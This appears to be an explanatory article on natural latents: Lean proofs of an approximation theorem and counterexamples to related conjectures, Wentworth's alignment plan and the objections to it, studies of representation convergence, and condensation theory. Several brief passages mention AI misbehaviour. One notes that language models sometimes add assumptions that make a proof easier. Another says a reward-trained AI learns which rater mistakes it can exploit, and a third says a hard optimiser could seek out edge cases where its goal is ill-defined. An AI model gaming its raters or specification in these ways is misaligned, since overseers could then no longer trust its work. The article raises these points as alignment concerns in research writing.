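Lorell posted a proof of the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any distribution over finite observables, some deterministic function Γ of the observables satisfies the following inequality for every latent Λ:

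I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C · [I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2)]

The same Γ works for every Λ. If each stochastic error is at most ε, the right side is at most 3Cε, so the theorem also gives the kind of bound the bounty required. Lorell proved the theorem with C = 1771. He gave no version of the proof in ordinary prose, and he listed a smaller constant, a simpler proof and an explicit construction of Γ as the next goals.

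Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still check that the formal statement means what its author intended. This check matters when language models help, because they sometimes add assumptions that make a problem easier. Before Lorell's post, another researcher had independently written a formal version of the conjecture without AI. That researcher used Lorell's files and a little connecting code to prove this version too, and ran the result through a checker designed to resist attempts to trick Lean.

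Contributors to the discussion soon improved the constant. Anthropic's model Fable reduced it to 698, and a later proof reduced it to 96. Lorell had estimated from numerical tests that the best possible constant was about 1.838. But another contributor posted a Lean proof that it is at least 1.948, so the tests had missed the worst cases.

The size of the constant determines where the theorem is useful. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a constant of 1771 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.77 bits, and a constant of 96 lowers this bound to about 0.1 bits. For Carol's coin, the exact bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so even the improved theorem only guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. A latent that is simply constant has an error of 3.9 bits.

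The discussion also includes a Lean proof, written mainly by OpenAI's GPT 5.6, for any number of observables. Its bound depends on that number. The proof covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the cases between them.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and its redundancy errors are at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. A counterexample from the model Claude Opus 5 shows that this stronger claim is false.

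For the two fair bits that differ with probability 0.1, a latent could reveal X1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 1% below that of a constant, and its redundancy errors total about 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent with no more mediation error than this cannot be constant, and every non-constant function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing X1 approaches zero.

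The failure depends on forbidding any increase in the mediation error. If the deterministic latent may have 0.006 bits more mediation error, a constant qualifies, and its redundancy error is zero. The sum in Lorell's theorem allows a larger mediation error to be offset by a smaller redundancy error in this way.

### The largest approximate redund

The May 2025 bounty concerns a different conjecture. A natural latent is the largest redund, but many distributions have no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether a largest approximate redund exists anyway. They wanted a latent Ω that is approximately redundant, has little randomness given the observables, and contains nearly all the information about the observables that any other redund with error at most ε contains. Redundancy here is the looser, stochastic kind. Each error of Ω should be at most a small constant multiple of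 ε. In the exact case, the block label meets these requirements. A proof for the approximate case would also have settled the April conjecture.

Grisha Pochuev posted a counterexample in the comments on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. Let X1 be a random string of n bits, and let X2 be a copy that is entirely erased with probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, because X2 determines that bit unless the copy was erased. Ω must therefore contain nearly all the information in each bit.

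If Ω keeps the whole string even after an erasure, its redundancy error is nε. If Ω is instead blank after an erasure, it reveals to someone who knows X1 whether an erasure occurred. The resulting error is about ε log2(1/ε) bits, which also exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. With 1,000 bits and an erasure probability of one in a million, the two errors are about 1,000ε and 21ε.

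The conjecture is therefore false as Wentworth and Lorell stated it, although a bound that grows with log(1/ε) or with the size of the observables could still hold. The bounty's terms allow partial payment for a counterexample, at Wentworth and Lorell's discretion. Pochuev's example does not contradict Lorell's theorem, which also counts mediation error. A single bit of the string leaves almost all the dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained, so it is far from being a natural latent.

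## Proposed uses in AI alignment and the objections to them

Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents as part of a wider plan for AI alignment, which Wentworth calls The Plan and writes about near the end of most years. *The Plan* (2023) describes it most fully. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then pick one of those concepts as a goal and write it into the part of the AI that searches for ways to achieve goals, a step Wentworth calls retargeting the search. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes this step as replacing the parts of an AI that act like a utility function with the user's values.

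For the plan to work, six things must be true:

1. Minds of many kinds that learn from the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis.
2. An AI's latents determine the human concepts that meet certain mathematical conditions. The agreement theorem supports this premise, provided that its assumptions about shared predictions and complete explanations hold.
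3. Researchers can find the structures inside the AI that represent those concepts.
4. One of the concepts is a good goal for the AI to have.
5. The AI has a general search process, and researchers can replace its goal.
6. The AI keeps pursuing the new goal as it becomes more capable.

Wentworth's argument for convergence comes largely from physics. In a gas, any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities grows with every collision. After a short time, an observer who began with even slight uncertainty can predict only what the energy, the number of molecules and the volume imply. Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* points out that this limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, because it comes from the gas itself.

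Shared concepts would not be enough to make an AI safe. Wentworth thinks ordinary training with rewards has only about a 10% chance of aligning an AI, even though he expects the AI to learn human concepts. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and an AI that predicts their ratings perfectly also learns which mistakes it can exploit. Under The Plan, researchers would instead choose the AI's goal directly.

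To do that, they would need to know where to look inside the AI. With current methods, researchers usually decide in advance what represents a concept, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space. These units often respond to several unrelated things, which *The Plan* takes as a sign that researchers have chosen the wrong units. Wentworth hopes for a theorem showing which structures in a trained network come to match natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers could then build what he calls a pragmascope, which would train a network on an environment and read off the concepts that many kinds of mind would share.

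### Translating concepts

The most direct use of natural latents is to check whether a human concept has a counterpart in an AI's model. Suppose X1 and X2 are small patches from a picture of a bicycle, and the concept is the bicycle's colour. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour as an example of a redund, because either patch reveals it. If the patches are independent given the AI's latents, those latents must determine the colour. The human concept need not also make the patches independent, as a full natural latent would, because the AI's latents already do.

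The check also works when its conditions hold only approximately. If the AI's latents leave 0.1 bits of dependence between the patches unexplained, and each patch leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the colour, then the AI's latents leave at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the colour. This shows that the AI's latents contain the information, but someone must still find the function that extracts it.

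Natural latents also suggest a theory of word meaning in which a word refers to a natural latent over some parts of the world. Two speakers who make the same predictions about those parts could then translate each other's words, even if their brains represent the world differently. A child who already has a short list of such latents would need only a few examples to work out which one a new word names. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it would still be hard for speakers to discover which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

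Because natural latents carry over to later theories, scientists can also apply the conditions as a test before a new theory exists. Newtonian gravity and general relativity agree closely about most planetary motion, so the guarantee could cover Newtonian concepts there, but not for observations on which the theories clearly differ, such as the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Wentworth and Lorell also hope to justify the choice of concepts in fields such as psychology, where factor models explain many test scores by a few hidden traits.

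### Calculating a natural latent

These uses assume that someone already has a latent to test. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell described how to calculate one from the joint distribution alone, using the same resampling as the partial fix for tiny mixtures. Their latent X′ consists of a fresh draw X′i of each observable Xi, conditional on all the other observables.

In a three-observable version of the earlier block example, a fair coin places all three observables in {1, 2} or all three in {3, 4}, and each takes either value in the block at random. The other two observables reveal only Xi's block, so X′i is a random value from that block. X′ therefore contains the block label plus unrelated noise.

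For a latent built this way, redundancy guarantees mediation. Let X−i stand for all the observables except Xi. X′i has the same joint distribution with X−i as Xi does, so it carries just as much information about X−i. The chain rule then gives:

I(Xi; X−i | X′) ≤ I(X′; X−i | Xi)

The left side is the part of the dependence between Xi and the other observables that X′ does not explain. The right side is the looser, stochastic form of the redundancy error of X′ from Xi.

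Resampling also produces a latent whose errors are within a fixed factor of those of the best available latent. If any latent over three observables has a mediation error of εmed and strong redundancy errors of at most εred, then the redundancy errors of X′ are at most 9εmed + 7εred. A large error in X′ therefore rules out a good natural latent of any kind. This result needs at least three observables. It follows from the chain rule, so it does not depend on the approximation that invalidated the August 2025 proof.

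Wentworth and Lorell tried the method on 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The quantity mediates perfectly between the measurements, but its redundancy error is about 2.14 bits, because all 24 together give that much more information about it than any one does. The resampled latent had almost the same redundancy error, 2.13 bits, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits.

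The method requires sampling each observable given the others, which is easy for normal distributions but much harder for images or text. It also produces a set of random draws instead of a readable concept. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests searching for a latent that has little entropy but shares as much information as possible with each observable, which may need less computation. In the original two-variable block example, the label shares the most information per bit of entropy. It has 1 bit of entropy and shares 2 bits in total with the observables, while a copy of X1 has 2 bits of entropy and shares 3, and the pair of X1 and X2 has 3 bits of entropy and shares 4.

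Starting in late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell also spent three to four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside a trained image-generating network, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head. The editor did not work well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because they learned little from it. They did not report mediation or redundancy errors for the network's latents.

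### Similar representations in neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell cite other evidence that networks converge on common concepts, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network processes images and the other text.

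The studies that test this hypothesis give two networks matching inputs and measure how similar the resulting activations are. They do not measure mediation or redundancy. Two networks that both stored an exact copy of X1 would be perfectly similar, but in the block example that copy has a redundancy error of 1 bit. Two networks could also contain the same natural latent but score as dissimilar because each holds so much detail that the other lacks.

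Similarity scores can also mislead for statistical reasons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some common scores rise with a network's width even when the two sets of activations are unrelated. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers from two networks inflates the scores further, especially for deep networks. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled which image went with which text, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs usually produce.

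They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. But another measure, based on whether two networks agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, kept a correlation of about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

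Later work disagrees about how far the convergence extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement about relations between inputs remains after calibration, globally as well as locally, and generally grows with model capacity. Like Gröger and colleagues, it found much weaker agreement under stricter measures that compare distances.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports less favourable evidence from language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training made the models less alike, with CKA similarity falling from 0.864 in untrained models to 0.612 in trained ones. The trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A high CKA score therefore does not show that two models have learned the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the measured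 alignment could be spurious correlation, and suggests studying what networks use their representations for.

### Objections about concepts and values

Wentworth is cautious about how much natural latents explain. According to the 2025 update, they specify what information must pass between parts of a system, but leave how to represent it largely open. They may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as a gas law, without giving the law itself, and they do not show how to generate a realistic low-level state from a high-level description. Wentworth understands even less about how networks come to represent the structure of their environment. He still calls natural latents a major foothold, but by 2025 he and Lorell had shifted their main focus to finding the next one.

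Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, criticised Wentworth's technical work before natural latents existed, so he was not criticising these theorems. Wentworth has since acknowledged that the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation badly, and he considers that problem basically solved.

A commenter on one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts objected that the approach is circular, because it starts from human concepts such as "dogs" and works backwards to a definition. In thermodynamics, by contrast, observations about heat came first and the concept of entropy came later. The resampling method partly answers this objection, since it doesn't require a starting concept. But someone must still choose the observables, and different choices can give different natural latents.

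The choice of observables also determines whether anybody cares about the latent. A natural latent determines every redund over its observables, including the irrelevant ones. If X1 and X2 are two halves of a photograph of a forest, a natural latent over them would have to include the camera's exposure setting and the time of day along with the type of trees. The two conditions do not single out the trees. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to people to pick the observables and, under The Plan, the alignment target.

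Another objection is that human values may not be natural abstractions. A commenter on the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist, but made an exception for concepts that depend on a particular kind of mind, such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness. People's values also change as they learn and reflect, and the commenter thought the direction of change depends on how human minds work. An AI might therefore need an indirect goal, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which is a concept it is unlikely to form without being taught.

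The agreement theorem answers part of this objection. Suppose recordings of two separate evenings each reveal what someone finds funny. An AI whose latents explain all the dependence between the recordings must have that information, whatever its architecture. But the theorem does not guarantee that an AI knows how someone's values would change after long reflection, because present observations may not reveal it. Another commenter added that giving an AI a humanlike mind would make it more likely to have concepts of human values, but would not help researchers point to those concepts.

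Another dispute is whether a mind has a goal that someone could replace. One commenter argued that values are spread across a mind in habits, drives and principles, so installing precise new ones might be as hard as building a new mind. One reply was that people can easily imagine having different goals, and can plan for them almost as well as they usually plan. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goal, at least for short periods.

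The first commenter accepted this for about ten minutes of work, but not for decades. If a person were edited to spend 50 years alone on an island working on one problem in number theory, they would have to be free to ask which questions are worth studying in order to solve it. That same freedom would lead them to ask why they are working on the problem at all. Natural latents do not bear on this dispute, because they concern what an AI represents, not how it uses its representations.

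Approximation causes a separate difficulty, because the errors of natural latents are averages over what the agents expect to see. *The Plan* observes that an approximate goal is safe to optimise if it is close to the true goal everywhere. If the two never differ by more than ε, the best outcome under the approximate goal is within 2ε of the best possible. A small average error doesn't guarantee this closeness. For example, a concept that is fully determined except in one situation in a million, where it is a coin flip, has an error of only a millionth of a bit, but an AI that optimises hard could seek out those situations. Wentworth's theorem about mixtures is a partial remedy because it limits the error within each component distribution, but someone would have to include the rare situations as a component.

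### Subgroups and condensation

Mediation creates a problem for broad concepts such as "human". Suppose the observables are descriptions of four people. All four descriptions share a bit h, which stands for what people have in common. The descriptions of persons 1 and 2, who come from the same region, also share a bit s, and those of persons 3 and 4 share a bit t. The three bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

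The bit h is a redund, but it leaves 2 bits of dependence unexplained, one within each region. Adding s and t to the latent removes this error, but the concept "human" then includes every regional subgroup. The expanded latent also fails redundancy, because person 1 reveals nothing about t. No exact natural latent exists over all four people.

One reply is to choose the observables differently, since h is an exact natural latent over persons 1 and 3, who come from different regions. The 2025 update describes a more general method, which breaks a large latent into components that are each natural over different parts of a system. Wentworth gives the example of dividing an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors.

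Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with such cases directly by using many latents. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory by imagining a clerk at an information desk. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

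In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. The score for a set of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, leaving out information that latents with more tags already supply. The score is never lower than the joint entropy of those observables, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

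The four people have a perfect condensation, which tags h with all four people, s with persons 1 and 2, and t with persons 3 and 4, and stores any private details separately. Answering a question about person 1 then requires only h, s and that person's own details. If a single latent held h, s and t, answering the same question would also require retrieving t, which has nothing to do with person 1.

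Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables agree on certain collections of latents, though not necessarily on individual latents. For each set of tags, all the latents whose tags include the whole set together determine the corresponding collection in the other condensation. For example, another agent could replace s with a bit that records whether s and h differ. This bit alone gives no information about s, but together with h it determines s.

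*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one observable together form a natural latent with weak redundancy. For the four people, these are h, s and t, which any three of the people determine. A condensation gives strong redundancy over a group only if almost no further structure is shared within part of that group.

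Some observables have no good condensation. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and X3 records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a perfect condensation could not store anything as shared between them. The three separate notebooks would then hold 3 bits, although the observables have a joint entropy of only 2 bits. Demski also notes that condensation ignores how much computation is needed, as does the agreement theorem for natural latents.

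Eisenstat's aims differ somewhat from Wentworth's. He prefers to explain how agents can come to share concepts without assuming that one way of describing the world is universally correct. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes cases where agreement is looser than a one-to-one match. For example, two agents might summarise a random walk by recording its position at different times. A small number of one agent's latents would then roughly determine each of the other's. In his main example of a nearly perfect condensation, the observations are sums of rolls from biased dice, and he asks for less artificial examples.

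Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, calculated the condensation score for features in small language models, including GPT-2 small. He compared sparse autoencoders, which describe activations by features that are mostly switched off, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the autoencoder's features came 86% of the way to the best possible score. The autoencoder also scored better than PCA on the openings of children's stories.

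PCA scored better than the autoencoder on a task in which the model had to recognise a repeated word from a list of 50. The autoencoder used a separate feature for each of a few words, while PCA divided the whole list into broad groups, which gave more information about the word. The score penalises both missed and misplaced shared information, so it measures something close to mediation and redundancy in trained networks. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree, but he suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the concepts they find.
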